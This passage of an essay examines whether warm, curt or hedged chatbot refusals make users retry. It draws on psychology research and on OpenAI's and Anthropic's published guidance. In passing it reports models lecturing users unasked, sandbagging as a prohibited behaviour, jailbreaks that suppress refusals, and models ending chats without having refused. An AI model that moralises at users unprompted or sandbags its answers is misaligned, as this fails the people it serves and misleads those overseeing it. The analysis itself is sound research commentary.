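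The chatbot was also correcting people rather than refusing them. It told them how to spend their own money and evenings, whereas an assistant that won't write a note leaves the user free to write it. A refusal like that seems like a smaller threat to freedom. Users may also accept more bluntness when they know a request is inappropriate. Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and colleagues in which people generally thought robots should respond to inappropriate requests directly and formally.

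The lack of reasons could also explain part of the difference. The researchers told the model behind the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, but did not tell the other two this. Participants commented mostly on tone, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the direct chatbot was both blunter and less informative, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much each contributed.

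### Users who feel misread

A user with a harmless purpose has a particular reason to object to a refusal, because the assistant has misjudged them. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had met a refusal while seeking support.

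One man told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him out, though he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had not asked for medical advice, and he said the reply infantilised him. The chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, so he also wondered what would happen to the information he'd shared. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said, "I can't break curses for you." She found such deflections insulting.

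Misreading raises r, but it should raise p too. A user who knows that the assistant misunderstood has good reason to explain, since the explanation might change its answer. This is probably the best argument against curt refusals, because it applies even to users who aren't angry. If the assistant gives its reason, the user can see the mistake and correct it in one message. If it only says "I can't help with that", a user who has done nothing wrong has to guess which word caused the refusal, and may try several rewordings before finding it.

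The interviews support the claim about feeling misread better than the claim about brevity. The reply about medical advice gave a reason and suggested an alternative, so it was not curt, and the man objected to that suggestion. Another interviewee had felt shame at blunt refusals but came to prefer them because "they're easy to identify". She disliked redirections to another topic, which Tang and colleagues call soft refusals, and described them as camouflaged. A user who doesn't realise that the assistant has refused may keep asking.

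### Short refusals and accusing ones

Much of the resentment in these examples comes from what the reply implied about the person, which has little to do with its length. "I can't write this note" is short and accuses nobody, while a long, apologetic reply can still be accusing, as in "I'm so sorry you're under this pressure, and I do understand, but it's important to be honest with your employer, and faking a medical document isn't appropriate."

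Zappavigna found the second pattern in chatbots' refusals of unsafe requests, which tended to open with an apology and then advise users about what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". This advice puts the chatbot in a position of authority over the user, so anyone who found the apology reassuring also has that to react to. She analysed the wording of refusals and did not measure how users responded.

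Apology and judgement also vary independently between models. In Li and colleagues' sample, Claude Opus 3 apologised about as often as GPT-4o, released in the same period, but was far more judgemental. A test of "warm" GPT-4o refusals against "cold" recent ones would therefore compare moral judgement as well as warmth. If the newer style drew more anger, researchers could not tell whether the missing apology was responsible.

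The reason a model gives for refusing may also matter. Li and colleagues point out that reasons assign responsibility. A model that cites its guidelines attributes the limit to something outside itself, while one that calls the request harmful presents that judgement as its own and faults the user. Cruz cites research showing that people blame others more for acts that seem within those others' control. If blame leads to anger and anger leads to escalation, an ethical reason should provoke users more than a policy one. This is a guess based on three separate findings, though, and one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees took blunt refusals as a "corporate" message, which suggests that citing company rules can also irritate people.

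The slip-and-correct chatbot is the best evidence that people react badly partly because they feel judged. Its messages were hesitant, wordy and ended with a gentle suggestion, yet they made people feel about as angry and threatened as the direct commands did. Participants called it "snarky" and "rude", although some found it funny. Softer wording did little good once people sensed disapproval. But the direct version also told people what they should not do, so the experiment had no condition that was blunt without being disapproving. It therefore can't show how a plain "I can't do that", the kind of refusal the argument is about, affects r.

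### Wanting to ask again and asking again

Defenders of firm wording can accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that curt refusals cause retries. Johnson, Roloff and Riffee's main result concerns the desire to persist, and people often want to argue but don't. Hample and Dallinger measured which messages people would be willing to use, and Cox and colleagues recorded what people said they would do in an imagined situation. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) found that users rated brief denials as more frustrating than other kinds, but that finding doesn't show what users wrote next.

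Anger can also lead people to do something other than retry. Many participants who met the direct chatbot said they would not want to engage with it further. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees switched to Gemini when ChatGPT refused her, and others came to accept their refusals, sometimes while still feeling hurt. In the model, r applies to any act of resistance, so leaving for a competitor may be as satisfying as sending another message and more likely to get the answer. Switching is also easier for a chatbot user than for the person at the bank counter, who has nowhere else to go that afternoon.

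The best behavioural evidence for this view comes from the Craigslist sellers in the previous section, who wrote back to reject tough offers more often than warm ones. They were selling real phones rather than responding to a hypothetical scenario, so the difference shows that people do openly resist bluntness. But they also accepted more of the tough offers. A chatbot's curt refusals could easily have the same mixed effect, making some users push back and others give in.

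## The case for separating warmth from firmness

Most of the evidence that soft wording invites retries, or that curt wording provokes them, comes from comparing messages that differed in more than one way. Neither Jeong and colleagues' bargaining experiments nor Cox and colleagues' chatbot study gives a separate result for a message that is kind to the person and leaves no doubt about the decision. People who want to separate warmth from firmness think refusals should do both.

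A pharmacist might say, "I'm sorry, I know you've come a long way, but I can't give you these without a prescription." The pharmacist sympathizes about the journey, but the decision depends only on the missing prescription. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury similarly advised negotiators to be soft on the people and hard on the problem.

In terms of the retry rule, the claim is that an apology barely changes p, the chance that the refuser will give in, once the refusal states a plain decision and a reason. Suppose "I can't write this note, it has to come from a doctor who saw you" lowers p to 0.02. If refusers who say this are equally likely to apologise whether or not they would give in, adding "I'm sorry" leaves p at 0.02. For a note worth 10, pV is then 0.2, and the warmth should keep r, the satisfaction of resisting, close to zero.

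If users still hear the apology as a sign of wavering, the result depends on how strong a sign they take it to be and on the effort of asking again. An apology that doubled the odds of the refuser yielding would raise pV to about 0.4, and one that tripled them would raise it to about 0.6. Neither would make a retry worthwhile if the effort is 2. If the effort is 0.5, as it might be in a chat window, only the apology that tripled the odds would.

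Warmth and hedging also tend to occur together, as they did in the messages of Jeong and colleagues' warm writers. A developer who trains a model to sound kinder could accidentally make it hedge more, and some evidence suggests that warmer models also give in more. Warmth and hedging can be separated in principle, but someone has to check that they stay separate in practice.

### Four refusals and three predictions

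The table ranks the refusals within each column by how many retries each view would lead us to expect. The entries are not estimates of actual rates.

| Refusal | If soft wording invites retries | If curt wording provokes retries | If clarity matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and clear | Some, often pleading | Fewest | Few |
| Warm and hedged | Most | Some, mostly polite | Many |
| Curt and clear | Fewest | Many, often angry | Few |
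| Curt and hedged | Some, mostly rephrasing | Most | Many |

People disagree about whether the warm or the curt version of a clear refusal leads to more retries. Those who think soft wording invites retries expect more after the warm one, while those who think curtness provokes them expect more after the curt one. If clarity matters most, both should lead to about the same number. The case for warmth would then need a different reason, such as not hurting people who have done nothing wrong.

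Comparing a curt refusal with a warm one would not quite settle whether warmth invites repeated attempts, because the warm one usually also gives a reason and an alternative, while the curt one gives neither. A fairer test would give two equal groups of users the same decision and reason, and add an apology and sympathy for only one group. A third group could get the decision alone, which would show how much the reason matters.

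All three views give a reason not to hedge a settled refusal. Adding "I don't think" gives hopeful users a reason to try again and doesn't help insulted ones. It also leaves users who would have accepted a refusal unsure whether they received one.

Sometimes, though, the assistant would change its answer if it knew more. It can then state the condition, as in "I can't write this note unless your doctor asked you to draft it." Suppose two users get this reply, and only one was asked by their doctor. That user might put the chance of a successful retry at 0.9, which makes pV 9, and should reply with the missing fact. The other might put it at 0.02, which makes pV 0.2, and stop. If the assistant instead said "I don't think I can write this note", both might put the chance at 0.25. That makes pV 2.5, which is more than the 2 needed to justify a retry, so both would try again even though one has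 nothing new to add.

Dishonest users can also learn from a stated condition what to make up. That may be acceptable for a doctor's note, since the condition lets honest users correct a mistake quickly. For a request that could get someone killed, a developer might reasonably prefer an equally definite refusal that doesn't explain what would change it.

### Matching the tone to the request

Even if warmth and firmness are independent, it doesn't follow that every refusal should be warm. Jackson, Wen and Williams made an early case against a single tone in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), arguing that when a robot rejects an unethical command, the face threat in its refusal should be proportional to the seriousness of the wrong. On this principle, a robot should mildly decline a request to bend a minor rule, but object strongly to an order to injure someone.

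They also tested what happens when the response doesn't fit the command. People judged mismatched refusals to be too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked the robot less. The experiment measured impressions of the robot, not whether a mismatched refusal makes people repeat the command. Still, the results suggest that warmth can be misplaced. For example, "I'm so sorry, I'd love to help" would be a strange reply to someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog.

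The principle is harder to apply in a chat, because the assistant has to judge how serious a request is from a few lines. If a model mistakes a question about breaking into the car detailing business for one about theft, a severe refusal insults an innocent person, while a neutral one only inconveniences them. Severity matching therefore makes misreadings more harmful, and they are already among the better explanations for why users resent refusals. A more cautious version would have the assistant show less sympathy as requests get worse, but accuse the user only when their purpose is plain.

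### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", and care covers attending to people's circumstances and following social norms. Being candid about a refusal and being considerate to the person therefore come under separate values.

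The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, so earlier versions' advice about how a refusal should sound may no longer apply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. If so, whether GPT apologises should depend more on the user than on a general rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI dropped "kindness" and "love humanity" as if they were matters of style.

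The limits are much less adjustable. OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by authority in the October 2025 version, from fixed "root" rules down to "guidelines", which a user can override just by the way they talk. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also describes most rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. This ranking comes close to separating warmth from firmness. A user who asks for a gentler manner should get a gentler refusal of the same request.

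The 2025 version also gave the model's own earlier messages no authority, so apologising warmly the first time should not commit the model to anything when the user asks again. But the user can't see this ranking and may well treat the apology as a small promise.

The October 2025 text was more specific about openness than the value headings are. If the model could not carry out an instruction, OpenAI wanted it to "be explicit about this" and then follow the remaining instructions. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements. Both came before the October 2026 revision, so they are better evidence of the direction of OpenAI's thinking than of its current rules.

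The 2025 text committed OpenAI to being transparent with ChatGPT users about the important rules and the reasons behind them, though primarily by publishing the Spec. Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles, which include this commitment, did not change. A company can keep such a promise while giving little explanation in an individual refusal, and most people who have just been refused a doctor's note won't read a policy document.

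Constantin reports that the new Spec also tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, which could apply to some warm refusals. "I wish I could write this for you" suggests that the assistant is willing but an outside rule prevents it, which gives a user who believes this a reason to look for a way around the rule. "I'm sorry, this leaves you in a difficult spot" is just as warm but doesn't suggest that the assistant disagrees with its own decision.

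Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which Anthropic calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The passage on declining, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, allows Claude to keep its reasons to itself where that seems prudent. But Claude "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" and should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Another passage he quotes rules out sandbagging, defined here as giving a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

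Anthropic therefore makes clarity a firmer requirement than explanation. Elsewhere in the constitution, it asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". That phrase could summarize the case for separating warmth from firmness, since it allows compassionate framing but discourages deliberate vagueness.

The constitution also lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked as a failing of overcautious models. But in Li and colleagues' sample, Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong in most of its refusals. The users hadn't asked for that judgement, though it may have been easier to justify for their plainly harmful prompts than it would be for a doctor's note. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says the same of its models and the Spec. These documents are good evidence of what the companies want but much weaker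 evidence of how a refusal will read, and neither company presents its guidance as based on tests of whether users retry.

### Partial help

A reply can also be kind by giving the user as much help as is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training models to do this. The older approach taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. That works badly when the same question could have an innocent or a dangerous purpose. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework could be planning a display or building a bomb. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the model's output is safe rather than on what the user intends, so the model can explain general principles and leave out details that would make an attack easier.

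During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, which are multiplied to give the reward. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a full but dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe completion that scored 0.6 and 1 would get a reward of 0.6, so the training favours it. A well-explained refusal with a useful alternative can also score for helpfulness, so the method discourages curt refusals even when the model can't safely provide anything the user asked for.

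OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues found that it made replies safer, particularly on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and considerably more helpful. The remaining failures were less severe. They measured the quality of replies, so their results don't show whether users who got partial help went on to ask for the rest.

There is good reason to think that partial help might invite repeated attempts. It shows that the assistant will discuss the subject, while a flat refusal puts the whole subject off limits. It also makes the boundary a question of how much detail the assistant will give, and people are used to negotiating over amounts. A user who has received the general principles could ask for a little more detail, then a little more again, without any request looking very different from the last. Each success would raise the chance that the next attempt works.

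Partial help also reduces what a retry is worth. Suppose the complete answer is worth 10 to the user and the safe part already provides 6 of that. Another attempt can then gain only 4. If the effort of trying again is equivalent to 2, the chance of success, p, must be above 0.5 for a retry to be worthwhile, compared with 0.2 after a flat refusal. This should work well for users with an ordinary purpose, who may find that the general answer was all they needed, but it should do little for someone who wanted the dangerous detail, because the safe part may be worth nothing to them and V is still 10.

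Defenders of partial help say the assistant can avoid blurring boundaries by stating what it has left out. For example, it could say, "Here is how electric igniters work in general. I won't give firing currents or wiring for a particular device." Without the second sentence, a user might mistake the omission for an oversight and innocently ask the assistant to fill it in. Tang and colleagues' interviewee who disliked "camouflaged" refusals had roughly this complaint.

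Naming the omission removes the doubt about whether the assistant withheld something on purpose. The user may still ask again because they think the line is in the wrong place, and a malicious user learns from the label which detail to look for elsewhere. The assistant also has to be able to keep to the line it states. "I won't give firing currents" rules out a specific kind of information, so both the user and the assistant can tell when a request crosses the line. If the assistant says "I can only speak generally" instead, the user can find out how much detail is allowed only by asking.

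### Ending the conversation

An assistant can also show that a decision is final by closing the conversation, without using harsher words. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot would apologise, say that it preferred not to continue, and make the user start a new topic. The wording was soft, even slightly hedged, but the user could not argue because the conversation no longer accepted replies.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a similar ability in August 2025, as part of its exploratory work on whether models have welfare that deserves protection. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts at redirection have failed, and must not do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to encounter the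 feature. The company now also uses it to enforce a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. The ban took effect on 12 November 2026 and exempts ordinary frustration and pushback.

These conditions make the feature a poor remedy for most retries. Rephrasing a request for a doctor's note three times falls far short of the threshold, and a user who pleads in real distress may be someone whose chat Claude must not end. Ending a chat brings p to zero for further messages in that thread, but a determined user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message to create a new branch, and try a different wording there with very little extra effort.

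Closing the chat may also annoy people more than a refusal does, however gently the assistant says goodbye. Brehm's account of reactance supports this, because closing the chat takes away the freedom to keep talking, which almost everyone expects to have. Goa notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so there is no public count of how many users come back and try again.

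*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested various models on real conversations and gave them a way to leave, such as a tool they could call or a phrase they could write. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. After correcting for false positives and for conversations that a different model had begun, the paper estimates a rate in real use of between 0.06% and 7%.

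In up to 13% of the continued conversations, a model left without having refused the request. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, tended to make models refuse less but leave more. The ability to leave could therefore be a useful backstop when someone has used a jailbreak to stop a model from refusing. But if a model sometimes leaves when it would have answered, users can't infer from a closed chat that their request was out of bounds, and it would be sensible for them to open a new chat and ask again.

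## Whether people hear a soft refusal as an unfinished decision

A user who asks for a doctor's note and reads "I'm so sorry, I don't think I can write this" might not notice that the assistant has refused. Or they might understand the refusal but think the answer could still change. Either could lead to a second request, but only the first is a misunderstanding that plainer wording would fix. People who say that soft refusals invite retries don't always say which they mean.

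### How people ordinarily say no

The best evidence on whether people understand soft refusals comes from conversation analysis, which studies recordings of everyday talk in detail, including the length of pauses. Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just Say No?*, used it to criticise date-rape prevention courses that taught young women to refuse sex with a plain, unexplained "no". They argued that people hardly ever refuse that way. People tend to accept an invitation immediately, often before the other person has finished speaking. When they refuse, they pause, begin with something like "well", add a compliment or apology, and give a reason. In one recording, someone invited for coffee calls the offer sweet, says "I don't think I can make it this morning", and explains that they have to stay near the phone. That refusal is both warm and hedged, and the person who invited them seems to have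 understood it.

Listeners often recognise a refusal before it arrives, and a silence of about 0.2 seconds after an invitation seems to be enough. One speaker says "you can both stay", hears nothing for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there is plenty of room. Another asks someone to make a phone call, gets a weak "yeah", and responds with "please", as if the answer had been no. Even parents refusing their four-year-olds often don't say "no", as Wootton found in 1981 from more than 100 requests recorded in Aberdeen homes.

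Kitzinger and Frith also ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students, who could describe these conventions. Many said they would soften a sexual refusal with "I'm not ready yet" or a compliment, and that a blunt no would seem arrogant or make them feel foolish. A 1994 guide to refusing had warned that such phrases could suggest a woman needed "a little more urging", which is almost the same worry people have about soft refusals from chatbots. Kitzinger and Frith reject this view. They argue that men use and understand indirect refusals everywhere else, so a man who claims not to have understood one is making an excuse for coercion.

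Their evidence on sexual refusals is indirect. The recordings contain none, and the focus groups show how women talk about refusing, not how men hear refusals. The case that people understand soft refusals is much stronger for ordinary requests and invitations.

Chat lacks some of the signals that listeners rely on. For example, users can infer little about a chatbot's answer from the pause before it. But they can see whether the reply contains what they asked for, a signal that an invitation to coffee lacks. A user who asks for a note and gets two sentences of sympathy can see that the note is missing. Users should therefore seldom miss a refusal when they asked for one recognisable thing, and miss it more often when the assistant supplies something similar.

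In one of the recordings, a speaker offers to show someone around a computer and perhaps teach them to program. After a pause of 0.6 seconds, the other person says, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved". The first speaker replies that it's really interesting. Kitzinger and Frith point out that trying to persuade someone shows you have understood that they don't want to do it. So this speaker understood a hedged refusal and argued with it anyway. The example counts against misunderstanding as the cause of persistence, but it doesn't show that hedged refusals discourage further attempts.

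In *A delicate balance*, Reichl and Kapogianni treat arguing with a refusal as a normal part of conversation, and they separate disagreement over what will happen from hostility between the people involved. They found 17 exchanges with both a refusal and irony in two collections of recorded English conversation, and 10 had no sign of personal conflict. Exchanges with irony are an unusual sample, so this proportion can't be generalized to all refusals, but people can evidently contest a refusal without being confused or angry.

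### When everyone softens a refusal

If nearly everyone softens a refusal, softness is poor evidence that a particular person will give in. In the earlier example of 100 refusers, those who would yield were three times as likely to use soft wording as those who wouldn't. Suppose instead that all 10 who would yield use soft wording, and so do 85 of the 90 who wouldn't. Only 10 of the 95 people who refuse softly would then yield, so hearing a soft refusal raises the requester's p only from 0.10 to about 0.105.

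On these numbers, a blunt refusal is much more informative than a soft one. All five people who use blunt wording are firm, so p falls to zero. A chatbot user for whom the effort of asking again is only 0.5 would retry after the soft refusal, since pV is about 1.05, but would stop after the blunt one unless it annoyed them. Switching to blunt wording could therefore reduce retries even if soft wording never encouraged them.

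People who are sure of their answer also have reason to be polite. *Please and no, thank you* (2022), which reports 12 experiments on politeness and compliance, found that people declined a request sooner when they could answer "No, thank you" than when they had only the less polite "No", a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Polite wording seems to make refusing easier, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the refuser is wavering.

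The bargaining experiments are a partial exception, since students expected more concessions from a buyer who felt guilty. But expressing guilt about an offer is less routine than saying "I'd love to, but I'm busy". It is also a much bigger admission than a stock apology, because it implies that the speaker may have taken too much.

### Hedges as tact or doubt

A hedge is harder to dismiss as politeness, because the speaker may really be unsure. Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested how people interpret hedges in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon, and to imagine the same for insomnia, which is about as common there. The order varied. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly"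 out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

| | Deafness | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| Took "possibly" as tact | 60% | 17% |
| Best-matching probability, among those who took it as tact | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Best-matching probability, among those who took it as doubt | 0.55 | 0.57 |

People more often took the hedge as kindness when the news was worse, and those who did so thought the bad outcome more likely. The 295 people who took it as doubt both times gave the two conditions almost the same probability. But everyone answered the question about tact last, so some may have chosen a high probability first and then picked the explanation that fitted it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news, which made the pattern clearer.

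The same split could occur with "I don't think I can write this note", which users could read as a tactful no or as a sign of doubt. Suppose 60% of users read it as tact and put p, the chance that a retry works, at 0.05, while the other 40% read it as doubt and put p at 0.25. If the note's value, V, is 10 and a retry takes an effort of 2, only the second group retries. The average p is 0.13, which makes pV 1.3, less than the effort, so an experiment that reported only the average expectation could lead readers to conclude wrongly that nobody retries.

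If the pattern for medical news holds for chatbot refusals, people should be more likely to hear a hedge as tact when the request is important to them, and as doubt when it is trivial. But users have more reason to take "I don't think I can" literally from a chatbot than from a family doctor, because they know that chatbots get things wrong, including what they are able to do. Probably fewer than 60% of users would hear it as tact. Even the people who thought the doctor was being tactful put the probability at only about 0.74, so a hedge that everyone recognised as polite might still leave people with some hope.

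### Wanting a yes

Someone who badly wants a yes may hear a refusal as less final than the speaker meant it. In *Unrequited love*, Wotman, Stillwell and Baumeister (1993) compared accounts of one-sided attraction from would-be lovers and people who had rejected someone. The would-be lovers, unlike the rejectors, believed that the attraction had been mutual, the other person had led them on, and nobody had definitely told them no. Many rejectors described the other person's persistence as intrusive and annoying.

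This conflicts with Kitzinger and Frith less than it seems, because a person can know that the answer was no every time they asked and still believe that it was never final. The accounts are also memories, which both sides had motives to shape. The would-be lover looks less foolish if the signals were mixed, and the rejector, who often felt guilty, looks kinder if they were clear. The accounts can't show who remembered the wording better.

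Baumeister later told *The Washington Post* that ambivalence from the person doing the rejecting prolongs hope. In the article, excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, one sign that people cling to is that the other person is too busy this week but might have time for a drink next week.

The retry rule treats p and V as independent, but people who want something more are probably also more hopeful of getting it. Take the user who stopped because the note was worth 10 and p was 0.10. If their job came to depend on the note and its value doubled to 20, pV would rise only to 2, not quite enough for a retry. If desperation also made them slightly optimistic and raised p to 0.15, pV would be 3 and they would ask again. Soft wording might affect such users more because it gives them a reason for optimism. However, few people want anything from a chatbot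 as much as a rejected lover wants a yes, and even a very plain refusal may not stop those who do.

### Apologies that hurt

An apology can also make a refusal hurt more without making it sound less final. Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017), in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, asked people to write a good way of turning down an online date, a new acquaintance, a roommate or a colleague who wanted to join a lunch group. Of the 1,096 usable replies, 39% contained an apology. Small teams of raters imagined receiving the replies. Overall, they expected those with apologies to hurt more, by 0.35 standard deviations, although apologies made no difference in the dating scenario. The writers chose whether to apologise, so the apologetic replies may have differed in other ways too.

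Two laboratory experiments avoided that problem. A trained confederate told each student, "No. I don't want to work with you", and for half of them added "I'm sorry" after the "No". The student then decided how much hot sauce the confederate, who disliked spicy food, would have to eat. In the first experiment, with 135 students, those who got the apology served an average of 5.82 grams and the others 3.19. In the second, with 236, the averages were 9.06 and 5.81 grams, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The combined effect was 0.27 standard deviations. The analysis of the second experiment excluded three students who had each served at least 189 grams. Two of them had received no apology, so including all three would probably have narrowed the gap.

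This experiment isolates warmth better than the bargaining experiments, because the decision stayed the same and only two words changed. It also challenges the assumption that warmth keeps r, the satisfaction of resisting, close to zero. But the students had no chance to ask again. Serving someone hot sauce is a way of getting back at them, and doesn't suggest that the student expected them to change their mind.

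The apology may have backfired partly because it came with "I don't want to". Freedman and colleagues suggest that apologies fail when people think the other person could have chosen differently. In a later experiment, 426 people watched a video in which someone turned down a roommate because they had already found another place. Viewers expected the roommate to feel about equally hurt with or without "I'm sorry" (5.20 and 5.21 out of 7). They expected an apology to make the roommate feel more obliged to express forgiveness, but not to feel more forgiving.

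Feeling obliged to accept an apology might discourage people from asking each other again, since it's awkward to say "that's all right" and then repeat the request, but a chatbot user can ignore the apology.

### Reasons as obstacles

Soft refusals usually come with a reason, which gives the requester a problem they can try to solve. Researchers who study requests call a stated reason an obstacle and distinguish three kinds: inability ("my car is at the garage"), imposition ("it would take me all day") and unwillingness, where the person doesn't want to do it. In speech, people tend to prefer inability because it blames nobody. The young women in Kitzinger and Frith's groups suggested headaches, tiredness and periods as excuses for this reason. But these excuses are temporary, so the requester can ask again later.

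In *Overcoming expressed obstacles to compliance* (1997), Ifert and Roloff found that people who were sensitive to others' expressions and good at adapting how they came across were more likely to keep persuading after unwillingness than after inability or imposition. They were also less likely to do facework, which means smoothing over the awkwardness. They persisted even though unwillingness might seem the most final of the three, because it leaves nothing to fix.

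A plausible explanation is that a socially skilled person can change someone's mind but can't remove a practical obstacle, such as a car being in the garage. Pique may also contribute, since "I don't want to" is more insulting than "I can't", and greater face threat is associated with a stronger desire to persist. The finding concerns people with particular social skills, so it doesn't rank the three obstacles for people in general. The requester's sex seems to matter less. *Responding to refusals of requests* found that men and women were similar in their desire to persist and in their use of persuasion, questions and forgiving statements.

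Leaving out the reason doesn't prevent an argument, because the requester can ask for it. Boster and colleagues (2009) tested a persuasion technique in which the requester responds to a refusal by asking "Why not?" and then tries to deal with the objection. They compared it with three other techniques, first asking 60 passers-by to watch a bicycle for 10 minutes and then asking 67 people to give up some free time for a good cause. The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Don't Take No For An Answer*, gives the percentages who agreed.

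| Technique | Watch a bicycle | Give time to a good cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Why not?" and answer the objection | 60 | 50 |
| Attach a weak reason to the request | 45 | 13 |
| Make a large request, then a smaller one | 20 | 36 |
| Make a small request, then a larger one | Not tested | 26 |

The top row overstates the effect of asking "Why not?" because it includes people who agreed immediately. In the bicycle experiment, about 40% did, so roughly a third of those who first refused agreed after the follow-up. If the three groups were the same size, that would be about four people, which is far too few for a reliable rate. The requesters had also been told to press for a reason, so the experiment doesn't show how often people do this unprompted.

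Asking again without addressing the reason for the refusal may work less well. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to take a group of young people on a two-hour trip to a museum, then asked them to take the same group on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the 16 who refused the museum trip, one agreed to the zoo trip.

Giving a reason should therefore raise p mainly when the requester thinks they can answer it. Someone who hears "I'm busy until four" has practically been told to come back at four. But if the reason is "It has to come from a doctor who saw you", an honest user has nothing to argue about unless a doctor did see them. An excuse is riskier than a real reason because the requester may remove the obstacle, find that the answer is still no, and learn that the first reason was false. They may then reasonably doubt the next one.

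Assertiveness manuals tell people to avoid this by giving no reason and repeating the no. A person can keep doing that when someone asks "Why not?", though many would find it uncomfortable. An assistant trained to answer questions will probably give its reason when the user asks, so refusing without one may only delay the argument by one message.

### "I can't", "I'm not allowed to" and "I won't"

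A chatbot can word the same refusal so that it sounds like any of several obstacles. The table shows what each wording might suggest about the doctor's note. The last column is a prediction based on research on people, not a finding about chatbot users.

| Reply | What the user may think is in the way | Likely form of a retry |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't write this note." | A missing ability, fact or permission | Supplying what seems to be missing, or rephrasing |
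| "I'm not allowed to write this note." | Someone else's rule | Asking for an exception, or looking for a loophole |
| "I won't write this note." | A decision | Arguing that the decision is wrong |

"I can't" works between people partly because the requester can seldom check whether it's true, but a chatbot user often can. If the assistant wrote them a cover letter five minutes ago, it can plainly write a note, so the user may decide that the real obstacle is something else and try different wordings to find out what. When something is missing, such as an attachment, "I can't" is accurate and doesn't cause this confusion if the assistant says what it needs.

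"I'm not allowed to" doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of obstacle. Arguing is pointless if the assistant has no power to change the rule. But, like "I wish I could", the phrase may lead a user to treat the assistant as an ally and suggest a way around the rule, perhaps by calling the note a template or fiction.

"I won't" is the wording hardest to mistake for a technical problem. Ifert and Roloff's result suggests that it could also attract the most persuasion from skilled persuaders. But their requesters were dealing with human reluctance, which a kind word or a better mood can change, while a fixed policy stays the same. The wording could still provoke users who think a machine has no business refusing them, and their retries would then come from r rather than p.

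The assistant can avoid some of these problems by giving the real reason along with the decision, as in "I won't write this note, because it has to come from a doctor who saw you". The user then doesn't have to guess why it refused. How users feel about such explanations is a separate question from whether they can argue with them.

### Telling the two kinds of retry apart

The user's next message often shows whether they understood the refusal. Someone who asked for a doctor's note and missed the refusal may reply "Great, make it for two days", as though the note were coming. Someone who writes "Please, I'm begging you", or explains that their doctor asked them to draft the wording, knows that the assistant has said no. An exact repeat of the request is ambiguous, because the user may have missed the refusal or may know that chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently.

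Judging by the evidence about people, outright misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most retries after an apology or an ordinary hedge. It is a more plausible explanation when the assistant changes the subject or leaves something out without saying so, and plainer wording should help in those cases.

The stronger case against soft refusals is that people understand them but expect them to change. Hedges probably encourage that expectation in users who take them as doubt. The evidence is weaker for apologies, since people who refuse firmly also apologize all the time. The evidence on giving reasons depends on whether the user can do anything about the obstacle. Users who fill a developer's logs with thousands of pleading messages have therefore understood the refusals, but something made them think it was worth asking again, or at least objecting.

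## How users rate different refusals

The claim that curt refusals provoke retries assumes that curt refusals annoy users and that annoyed users ask again. Several research groups have tested the first assumption by showing people chatbot refusals and asking how frustrated or satisfied they felt. These ratings are the closest thing to a measurement of r, the satisfaction of resisting, although a frustrated user may not want to resist.

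### What a reason or an alternative adds

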